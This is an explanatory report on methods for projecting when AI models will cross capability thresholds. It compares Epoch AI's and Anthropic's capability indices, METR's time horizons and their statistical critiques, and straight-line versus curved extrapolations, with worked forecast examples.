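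This could happen in two ways. First, new benchmarks might cover narrower or wider ranges of ability than old ones. The equation can in principle separate this from a change in the models, because it estimates a slope for each benchmark, but only if all benchmarks share the logistic shape. Second, the mix of subjects might shift. Models trained to reason step by step arrived in 2024, at about the same time as many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. As these tests joined the pool, the measure of general capability shifted toward what the new models were good at, which may explain part of the faster growth in ECI since then.

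Benchmarks from 2024 onward have fitted slopes that are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier ones, which is consistent with newer models having improved more at reasoning than at other things. If they had, reasoning tests would separate them unusually fast and look steep. But the slopes would look the same if designers had started to write tests with a narrower range of difficulty, so this evidence is weak.

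Ho and colleagues ran two checks that bear on the objection. In the first, they dropped benchmarks at random and refitted everything, 100 times. Across the refits, the best models' capability rose by a median of 0.54 units a year, against 0.55 with all benchmarks, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. For a threshold one unit away, that range means a wait of 1.6 to 2.3 years. So the trend does not depend on a few odd benchmarks. But a random selection from a pool that leans toward reasoning will usually lean the same way, so the check would miss a bias that most of the recent tests share.

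The second check compared benchmarks on which a leading developer had published a score with those on which none had. Developers have more reason to train for the first group. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on that group, which is less than three months of progress at the usual rate, and random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps of similar size. This is some evidence against heavy gaming by developers. It doesn't address the complaint about designers, because all the benchmarks in this comparison date from 2024 or later and both groups could share the same slant. A better check would keep the mix of subjects the same across easy and hard benchmarks.

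A model's score can depend on the mix of benchmarks used to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model that scores 160 on mathematics and 155 overall. According to Epoch AI, the best models have lately gained about 14 points a year, so this 5-point difference equals about four months of progress.

These indices are poorly suited to projecting when AI will cross a threshold for a single danger, such as cyber attacks. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 of them to a separate fit to produce a Cyber ECI. Epoch warns against using its domain indices to compare long-term progress between fields, because its method scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. In the joint fit, unusually fast progress in one field shows up mainly as steeper slopes on that field's benchmarks. A forecaster can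 use the Cyber ECI to see that one model is better at cyber tasks than its general ECI suggests, but not whether cyber skill is growing faster than general capability, which is the kind of rate needed to project a crossing date.

### A developer's internal version

Developers can apply the same method to their own results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview introduced the Anthropic ECI, or AECI, which the company uses to check whether its models' progress is speeding up. Mythos Preview scored above the earlier trend. Anthropic still reported the AECI in its documentation for Claude Opus 5, a later model.

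Anthropic started from Epoch's implementation and merged its own results with public ones. The fit covers about 300 models, most of them from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The internal benchmarks help with some of the weaknesses of the public index, since a company can test its models on far more tasks than it publishes. But there are still too few hard tests. Most of the benchmarks were easier than Mythos Preview's level, so its AECI has wide error bars.

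Anthropic names the selection of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty. A different reasonable selection could give more or less weight to Mythos Preview's strengths. The company used the benchmarks it regularly tracks and acknowledged that this is also a selection. Its error bars reflect this uncertainty because they come from 100 refits, each using a random 80% of the benchmarks. Epoch's published intervals come from a fit to all its benchmarks, so the two sets of error bars measure different kinds of uncertainty.

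Both indices produce numbers of similar size, but plotting them on one chart can mislead because no single formula converts the scores for all models. The indices differ in which skills they weigh, so a model might gain five points on one and two on the other. If they differed only in zero point and unit, two models scored on both would be enough to convert between them. The link between Anthropic's internal results and the public ones also rests on only a few shared tests and models. For this reason Anthropic gave its version a separate name and warned that its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

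Outsiders can't recalculate AECI either, because most of the benchmarks are private. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a blog post by a statistical consultant, uses values read off a plot because Anthropic had published them in no other form. If a developer set a threshold in AECI, the public would have to trust the developer to report when a model had crossed it.

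## Scales that express ability in human working time

An ECI of 170 means little to anyone who does not know the index. METR reports ability in a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task. A model with a time horizon of two hours has about a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), using 170 automatically scored tasks from software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the script from a list of four file names, take a person a few seconds, and the longest take up to 30 hours. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of thirty.

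METR then pays professionals to attempt the tasks and times them. These professionals have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task's length is two hours, because √(1 × 4) = 2.

Each model attempts each task several times, eight in the original study and six in later ones. Every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. If a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at a level that represents human performance.

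Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

probability of success = σ(β (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. The equation has the same form as Epoch AI's, with ln h in the place of capability and ln t in the place of difficulty. But METR gets the difficulty of a task from human working times, whereas Epoch AI estimates it from the models' own results. The equation is easier to read as odds:

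odds of success = (h / t)^β

When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the odds are 1 to 1, so h is the 50% horizon. If β is 1, a task half as long has odds of 2 to 1, or 67%, and a task twice as long has odds of 1 to 2, or 33%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, and that AI agents usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than a person would. People often mistake the horizon for the time a model can work on its own.

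A model with a two-hour horizon may also solve some two-hour tasks every time and fail others every time, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This matters for danger thresholds because an attacker gains little by retrying a task the model always fails, but may gain a lot by choosing an easier target.

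### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

METR also publishes 80% horizons. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). This is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and less if the curve is flatter. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to β between about 1 and 0.77.

A single model's 50% and 80% horizons can differ widely. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a record at the time, but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Older models had already reached about the same 80% horizon. A developer would therefore have seen a large step toward a threshold set on the 50% horizon but almost none toward one set on the 80% horizon.

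*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) offers a simple explanation of why agents succeed less often on longer tasks. If an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of human work that a task contains, its success rate halves each time the task grows by a fixed amount, just as a radioactive substance halves in a fixed time. On this model, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. The measured gap is wider, perhaps because tasks of the same length vary in how hard they are for an AI, which flattens the curve of success rate against task length.

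The two curves differ more at higher success rates. For a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours, they give these horizons:

| Success rate | Constant chance of a fatal mistake | Logistic curve with a fivefold gap between 50% and 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 2 hours |
| 95% | 44 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 3 minutes |

METR does not report 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. If faults made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model would score only 98%.

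The appropriate success rate for a threshold depends on the consequences of failure. If attackers can fail unnoticed, an 80% horizon would give warning too late. If one mistake on a task does serious damage, even 80% is low. In the original study, both horizons doubled about every seven months, so using 80% instead of 50% delays the projected crossing date by a fixed period but leaves the projected growth rate the same. A fivefold gap between the two horizons is 2.3 doublings, or about 16 months at that pace.

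### Why hours appeal to people who set thresholds

A time horizon is already a number, unlike the verbal thresholds in most company policies, and a reader can still picture what it describes. Kwa and colleagues projected that AI would reach a horizon of one month of human work, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, projects METR's horizons to a workday of 8 hours, a week of 40, a month of 167 and a year of 2,000.

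The unit also stays the same when the test changes. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, it re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, and the new values generally lay within the error bounds of the old ones. A policy with a threshold of 167 hours would not have needed rewriting, whereas one with a threshold in ECI might. The policy would still have to specify the tasks and success rate.

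Although hours form a ratio scale, a model with a 12-hour horizon isn't necessarily twice as able as one with a 6-hour horizon. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Lee (2026) notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. If ability were proportional to hours, those two months would have brought as much progress as the whole history of AI before them, which hardly anyone believes.

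METR therefore projects the logarithm of the horizon, on which each doubling is an equal step:

crossing date = today + doubling time × log₂(threshold / current horizon)

From 12 hours to a month of work is 3.8 doublings, or about 27 months if each doubling takes seven months. A straight line through the same two models, plotted in hours, would rise by 3 hours a month and take more than four years to cover that range. A line through two models is only an illustration, and METR's estimates for single models are very noisy. Even when a scale has a natural unit, the forecaster has to choose whether to extrapolate in that unit or in its logarithm.

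These scales also depend on whose working time is measured. Kwa and colleagues gave problems from METR's software to outside contractors and to the people who maintain that software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times longer. The models performed about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. METR therefore advises interpreting a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or freelancer two hours. Work that takes a contractor a month might take a maintainer 9 to 33 hours, so people who agree on a threshold of "one month" could mean quite different things by it.

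An error of this kind has a limited effect on a logarithmic scale. If every human time were too long by a factor of ten, every model's horizon would be ten times too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. The crossing date would move by 3.3 doublings, or just under two years at seven months each. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the trend than in any model's horizon because all the models take the same tasks, so an unusually easy or hard selection also shifts their horizons together.

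### Equal multiples of time, unequal steps in difficulty

Projecting the logarithm of the horizon makes sense only if every doubling of task length adds about the same amount of difficulty for AI. METR's curve assumes this. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested the assumption on METR's public data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

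They replaced the logarithm of human time in the equation with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces. They fitted its shape to the data, with the constraint that a longer task can never count as easier than a shorter one. All 26 systems share one curve, which can be read as a conversion from human time to difficulty for an AI.

A second, more realistic version of the model lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and lets related tasks be hard or easy together. It also accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts at a task to end the same way. In 83% of the sets of repeated attempts, the attempts all passed or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent.

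Because a flexible curve can fit almost any past data, Nguyen and Fithian judged their curves on tasks left out of the fit. They divided METR's 79 families of similar tasks into five groups, fitted the curve to four, predicted the results in the fifth, and repeated this for each group. Splitting by family matters because the predictions would look too good if the fitted tasks included near copies of the test tasks.

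The baseline for comparison was a straight-line version in which all AI systems share one slope, chosen because it predicted better than METR's own version on 11 of 12 measures. Both new models predicted better than this baseline on all 12, but the measures score the same predictions in different ways, so this is weaker evidence than 12 independent tests would be. For most individual systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Much of the gain came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

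The fitted curve relating task difficulty to human working time is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. For the AI systems, a task that took a person 30 minutes was hardly harder than one that took 2 minutes. A model with a horizon of 3 minutes therefore needs only a little more ability to reach 30 minutes. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes far more, although both are tenfold rises and look equally large on METR's chart. Models with horizons of 4 and 15 minutes also differ little in ability, since they have similar chances of success on tasks of every length.

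GPT-4, with a horizon of about 4 minutes, was in this flat stretch. A forecaster who measured horizons with the new curve while models were crossing the stretch would have seen very fast growth and projected it into a range where each doubling is harder. The strongest recent models are well past it, and for them the old and new curves are nearly the same.

METR's published horizons are less distorted than this suggests. Nguyen and Fithian's second model also gives each AI system an ability score with no time unit, much like a capability in ECI. After they changed its zero and unit to match METR's chart, the score tracked the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), more closely than their own improved horizons did. They think this is because the flat stretch is short. An ability score depends on results from all the tasks, so a straight line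 estimated ability well enough, even though it converted ability into minutes badly around that stretch.

METR's values can show a steady rise in ability even where the conversion to minutes is wrong. But to project when a model will reach a threshold of one month, a forecaster has to know how much ability a month-long task requires. Nguyen and Fithian tested only the relation between time and difficulty. They assumed that the tasks represent real work and that the human times are sound.

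### Where human time predicts success poorly

Human time is a useful measure of difficulty only if models fail more often on tasks that take people longer, as they do on METR's software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report two studies in which this relation was weak. In METR's study of other domains, Kwa and Cheng (2025) found a low correlation between human time and AI success in video understanding and doubted that a time horizon was a sound measure there. Mertens and colleagues (2026) used thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on tasks from the labour market and also found that human time predicted success poorly.

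When success depends only weakly on task length, the horizon is unstable, because the fitted curve is almost flat and a small improvement moves the point where it crosses 50% a long way. Suppose a model's success rate at its old horizon rises from 50% to 55%. The horizon grows by a factor of 1.2 if the slope β is 1, but by a factor of 7.4 if β is 0.1. With a slope that small, a model could cross a threshold set on the horizon by luck.

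METR found exponential growth in other domains similar to that on software tasks, but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If only the level differs, a forecaster can correct for it with a fixed delay. There was a similar pattern within METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer ones on 16 signs of messiness, such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar pace on both.

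That is only partly reassuring, because even METR's messiest tasks are tidy. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a computer scores all of them, none involves other people or AI agents, and very few penalize mistakes. He also objects that the human times come from a small and biased sample of METR's peers. The contractors' results support his concern about who supplies the times. But human time predicts quite well which software tasks models can solve, so his conclusion that the benchmark shows almost nothing of substance goes too far.

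OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents completed real research tasks at the company without help. On tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. A logistic curve through the October figures would cross 50% at a little over two hours, far below the 12 hours METR had estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ and OpenAI's human times are estimates, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

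The pace is harder to judge. In October the agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they did in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could complete around a third of the time more than doubled in seven months. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looks instead at the 80% horizon in OpenAI's data and finds that it grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. He concludes that performance on real work is falling further behind the benchmark. Both observations can be true if agents' ability to finish long tasks occasionally is improving faster than their reliability on short ones.

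A single time horizon obscures large differences between types of task, even within one company. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models. A threshold for one dangerous skill would need human times and model results for that skill.

### The ceiling of METR's task set

METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with Time Horizon 1.1. It put this warning on the chart when it added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. To place a model on the scale, METR needs tasks the model can solve and harder ones it can't. The set has few tasks of 16 hours or more, and strong models solve some of those as well, so the point where their success rate falls to 50% lies near or beyond the longest tasks. Lee describes this problem for Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon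 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The results ruled out a short horizon but weren't enough to determine how long the true one was.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replies that the test still has plenty of room at 80% success. He is right, and a developer could keep measuring by moving its threshold to the 80% horizon. With a fivefold gap, the 80% horizon reaches 16 hours when the 50% horizon reaches 80 hours, which is 2.3 doublings after the 50% horizon reaches 16 hours. That gives the developer more time to measure, but a threshold of one month is also further away at 80% than at 50%, and no task in the set is long enough to check it.

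Human times are least reliable for the longest tasks. In the original study, researchers estimated the time for 21 of 169 tasks because there were no timed attempts. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks in the later set had no usable measurements, often because too few people had succeeded. Even where measurements exist, METR averages only the successful attempts, and in the original study only 286 of the 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. If the people who failed would have needed more time, the average is too short. METR thinks a larger error makes its times too long, since its contractors know less about each task than someone who does that work every day.

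Timing people on much longer tasks takes a lot of labor. Four attempts at a single month-long task would take 668 hours, more than a quarter of the 2,529 hours of human work in the original study. Yet people often set thresholds at such lengths. A month is more than five times as long as METR's longest task, which takes 30 hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* follows METR's rule and leaves models with horizons above 16 hours out of its fit, so its threshold of one work year is at least seven doublings beyond the horizon of any model it used.

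Nobody knows how difficulty rises over that distance. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the curve could have another flat stretch there, or a steep one. Suppose horizons double every four months and a model has just reached 16 hours. A month of work is 3.4 doublings away, so the model family should reach it in about 13 or 14 months. The wait would be about 7 months if each doubling in that range took half as much extra ability as before, and about 27 months if each took twice as much.

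On 20 November 2026, METR published an update to its tests, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker where the work required judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A task that every model fails shows that the models' ability is below some level, but not how far below, so it can't be used to measure the rate of progress until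 some model succeeds.

The times for the new long tasks are estimates, and errors in them could distort the projection more than an error that affects the whole scale. If the estimates for long tasks are twice the true times, the newest models' horizons may be overstated by up to a factor of two, while those of older models hardly change. The trend would then look faster than it is, and the projected date for crossing the threshold would be too early.

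## When a straight line is a good forecast

Even on a scale that measures ability evenly, a straight-line projection is right only if progress continues at the same pace. There are good reasons to expect it to do so over the next year or so. Over longer periods the evidence is weaker, and forecasters using the same results can disagree by years because they fit different curves or start from different years.

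### Why progress might stay steady

AI developers have increased their resources at a fairly regular rate. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs doubles about every nine months, and earlier research which found that performance rises roughly in step with the logarithm of computing power. If both patterns hold, performance rises in a straight line over time. Computing power that doubles every nine months grows tenfold in about two and a half years. If each tenfold increase adds 10 points to a capability index, the index gains about 4 points a year.

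Progress can also be steady because it comes from many small improvements, and those that do better than expected tend to offset those that do worse. If about 100 equally useful improvements arrive at random each year, the yearly total typically varies by about 10%. With only four, it varies by about 50%. This averaging fails when one new idea matters more than all the others together.

Short projections also have a decent record. Even *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that a line which has been steady for many years often continues for another year or two. (Its objection is that nobody knows which height on the line matters.)

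A straight line recently gave a good forecast on ECI. Epoch AI fitted the line to the scores of record-setting models released between September 2024 and June 2026. For 3 September 2026, it predicted a score of 165.3, with a 90% interval from 162.0 to 170.8. OpenAI began releasing Astra that day, and Epoch AI scored it at 167. The forecast was too low by less than two points, or about six weeks of progress, but it extended only three months ahead.

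### Curves that agree about the past

On METR's logarithmic chart, a straight line stands for exponential growth in hours. Progress could also follow an S-shaped curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off at a ceiling. If E is the horizon that exponential growth alone would give and K is the ceiling, the horizon on the S-shaped curve is

horizon = E / (1 + E/K)

While E is far below K, the bracket is close to 1 and the two curves are almost the same. A model at 10% of the ceiling is 10% below the exponential. If horizons double every four months, the model reaches that level less than three weeks later than the exponential would. At half the ceiling, the delay is still only four months.

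Measurements are too rough to show such small gaps. On METR's newer task set, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. If horizons were going to level off at about 53 hours, ten times that value, this result would look the same as it would on an endless exponential, but no model would ever reach a threshold of one month of work (167 hours).

METR gives a related reason for not fitting S-shaped curves. When only the early part of the curve is available, small changes in the data greatly change the fitted ceiling. METR also sees no sign that growth in the horizon is slowing, but by the formula, a slowdown would hardly show until models were close to the ceiling.

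Progress could instead be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Two doublings then take 7.6 months instead of 8, a difference that would be hard to notice, but five take 16.4 months instead of 20. The times add up to only 40 months however many doublings there are, so the formula gives an infinite horizon after 40 months. The formula must fail before then, but it could hold for long enough that AI reaches a threshold a year earlier.

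The statistical analysis *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares four curves for the growth of ability, using METR's newer results up to GPT-5.2. One is a straight line, two bend upward and one levels off. All four fit about equally well, but the curve that levels off almost never reaches a time horizon of one month, while the other three eventually do.

A commenter replied that METR has data back to 2019, and that the alternatives would probably fit the earlier years worse. When the analyst added those years, the four curves still fitted about equally well. But the comparison scored the curves on how well they predicted individual results left out of the fit, most of which had other results shortly before and after them. A curve can do well on that and still predict next year's models badly.

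### How the fitting period changes the pace

The fitting period is the span of past results a forecaster uses to draw the line. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time for models since 2024 is less than half that for all models since 2019. The table below starts from Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and shows when models are projected to reach a horizon of 167 hours, five doublings above that model's.

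| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Projected one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 |

The model and the threshold are the same in all three rows, but the dates are up to 17 months apart.

A long fitting period averages out errors in individual measurements. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a critique of METR's measurements, points out that the trend is visible over several years but not over short spans. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was clearly more capable than GPT-4, released 15 months earlier, but the error bounds on their time horizons overlap substantially. However, a long period can mix an old pace of progress with a new one.

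Later results favoured the short period. METR's original paper found that exponential growth fitted the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than the alternatives it tried. At the paper's doubling time of seven months, horizons would have grown by a factor of 2.4 in the next nine months. According to METR (2026), they grew by a factor of about 6, doubling every three and a half months.

The original report mentioned that progress might have sped up in 2024, to one doubling every three to five months. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* notes that this estimate rested on only six data points. The speculative estimate implied growth by a factor of 3.5 to 8 over those nine months and turned out to be right, while the well-supported one was too slow. This is only one case, and a forecaster who always trusts the latest six models will often mistake noise for a change of pace.

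Changing the tests can also change the measured pace of progress. When METR moved to its newer task set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, so the line became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different range of difficulty. A forecaster should re-estimate older models' results on the new tasks before concluding that AI progress has sped up.

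After publishing the January figures, METR made another correction, this time to its statistical model. The change lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). That makes recent growth slightly slower. If the newest horizon fell by 20% and those from early 2024 stayed the same, the doubling time since 2024 would lengthen from 89 to about 92 days.

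### The change of pace in 2024

ECI also rose faster from 2024 onward. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits a line with one bend to the record-setting models, and the best fit puts the bend at 8 April 2024. ECI rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it. Reaching a threshold 15 points away would take 22 months at the old pace and less than 12 at the new one.

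A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared them using measures of fit that penalise extra parameters. The line with a bend still scored better. To see how much this result depended on individual models, Epoch AI repeated the comparison on 2,000 random resamples of the 17 record-setting models. The line with a bend scored better in 80% to 90% of them, depending on the measure.

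The date and size of the change are much less certain. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the pace may have risen by a factor of 1.3 to 3.1. On METR's horizons, the same method put the change in October 2024 and its size at 40%. The change is usually attributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, but the first of these came out in September 2024, five months after the best-fitting date for the change in ECI. Either that date is wrong or something else contributed.

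Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) later compared more shapes of curve. The researchers fitted eight curves to the earlier part of each series and checked how well they predicted the following six months. They then added one more result to the fit and repeated the test.

Progress had sped up on three of the four measures the researchers tried: ECI, METR's horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted these three best. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several curves that bend steadily upward predicted nearly as well, so the researchers could not settle on one growth rate.

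The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no change of pace, but Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. The other three measures lean toward programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can train models on the results. A forecaster with a threshold for some other skill should not assume that progress on that skill sped up too.

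The success of the two lines is also partly due to hindsight. In early 2024 there were no public reasoning models, so no one could have drawn the second line from public results. A forecaster who drew the single line then had no way to know that it would soon be too slow, and someone who uses the steeper line now has no way to foresee the next change either.

That change could also be a slowdown. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, makes up a sizable share of computing costs. A developer can raise that share tenfold without buying more computers while it is small, but not once it reaches a third. Astra's score gives no sign of a slowdown in ECI up to September 2026.

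### Counting only the record-setters

Forecasters usually draw the line through models that set a record when they came out. This makes sense for a danger threshold, because the most capable model is the one likely to cross it first. If the fit included every model, small and cheap ones would pull the line down, and its slope would depend partly on how many such models companies released.

A line through record scores can be misread between records. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on ECI, and the models that followed in July and August, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, scored slightly lower. By the end of August the line stood at 165.0, 2.5 points above the best model, which could easily have looked like a slowdown. A week later, Astra scored above the line. The line estimates the next record-setter's score, so a model crosses a threshold when it is released, not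 when the line reaches that threshold.

Record scores are also partly luck. When several models are about equally good, the one with the luckiest test results sets the record. More frequent releases create more chances for a lucky result, which can make the line steeper even if AI is not improving faster.

Epoch AI checked whether this choice had produced the 2024 speed-up. Its researchers repeated the analysis with the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not those models set records. They also repeated it with the best score available on each day, and with a straight line drawn from each record to the next so that frequent releases would not count for more. The broad conclusions stayed the same.

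### Release date or training compute

A forecaster can put training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, on the horizontal axis instead of the release date. This matters if spending changes. In the earlier example, an index gained 4 points a year because compute doubled every nine months. If compute starts to double only every 18 months, the index gains 2 points a year and takes six years instead of three to reach a threshold 12 points away. A line drawn against dates would not reflect the slowdown until new scores came in. By using compute, the forecaster could account for it at once, but would also have to predict how fast compute will grow.

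Pimpale and colleagues compared the two axes on past data. Their one-step methods used an S-shaped curve to predict a benchmark score directly from compute or release date. Their two-step methods first used a straight line to predict a model's general capability, then an S-shaped curve to convert that capability into a benchmark score.

They measured general capability in two ways. One was the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The other was PC-1, a weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures as much of the difference between models as possible. Two axes and three options for the middle step (none, Elo or PC-1) gave six methods.

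The researchers sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the oldest group to predict the second, then to the oldest two to predict the third, and finally to the oldest three to predict the fourth. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points for record-setting models on six benchmarks.

| Middle step | From training compute | From release date |
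|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date did better than compute in both two-step methods. It reflects better training methods as well as more computing power, while compute leaves out the training methods. The compute figures also covered only the main training run, not later training or the extra calculation that reasoning models do while answering. Developers no longer publish these figures for most leading models.

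Compute predicted scores better than release date, however, when the researchers included all 38 models and not only the record-setters. The error was 10.2 points with compute and 14.6 with release date. Companies release small models all the time, so we can infer little about a model's score from a recent release date unless the model is among the best.

The methods had to predict only short periods, some of them two months long, with few record-setters in each. Pimpale and colleagues concede that they have little evidence about longer forecasts.

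### Forecasts for early 2026

In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used the method based on release date and Elo to forecast results for AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks. PC-1 had done slightly better, but Elo ratings were available for almost all leading models. They forecast results on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark; Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises; and RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering.

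They made separate forecasts for simple and strong elicitation, because the software around a model greatly affects its score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their own simple tools, while the best public system known to use that model solved 62%.

| Benchmark | January 2026, simple tools | January 2026, best tools | Projected crossing of a high mark | 95% interval |
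|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | 1, the expert level, in December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

All the crossing dates except RE-Bench's assume the best tools. With simple tools, the date for SWE-bench Verified moves to January 2028, almost two years later. A developer that tests its models with simple tools could therefore be very late in preparing for what outsiders will be able to do with them.

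The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was somewhat too high. Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, six points below the forecast for January. The gap is within the method's typical error on past data. The benchmark was also faulty. The Decoder, in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, describes an audit in which OpenAI examined 138 of the problems that models often failed. At least 59% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Such tests lower scores, but the audit also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores.

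On Cybench the forecast was probably too low. It was 66% for January, but Anthropic reported in autumn 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 76.5% of the exercises with ten attempts at each. Ten attempts make the test easier, so the two numbers are not fully comparable. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too cautious, because nearly all the models in their fit predated reasoning models.

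### A projection that failed

FrontierMath Tier 4, the benchmark's extra-hard part, is an example of a much larger miss. The best score rose from about 5% at launch in July 2025 to 48% in May 2026. Suppose a forecaster had used these two scores in May to project when a model would reach 97.6%.

| Scale with steady progress | Pace per month | Projected score, September 2026 | Projected date of 97.6% |
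|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 4.3 points more | 65% | April or May 2027 |
| Logit | odds times 1.33 | 74% | June 2027 |
| Logarithm of failure rate | failures times 0.94 | 59% | August 2030 |

Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The lines in percentage points and logits predicted this score seven to nine months too late, although they projected only about a year ahead. If the score had been a danger threshold, a developer that relied on either line would have had four months to prepare instead of a year.

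The test had changed in the meantime. In June, Epoch AI published a corrected version with 43 problems instead of 50, after an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Wrong official answers could have made the May score too low.

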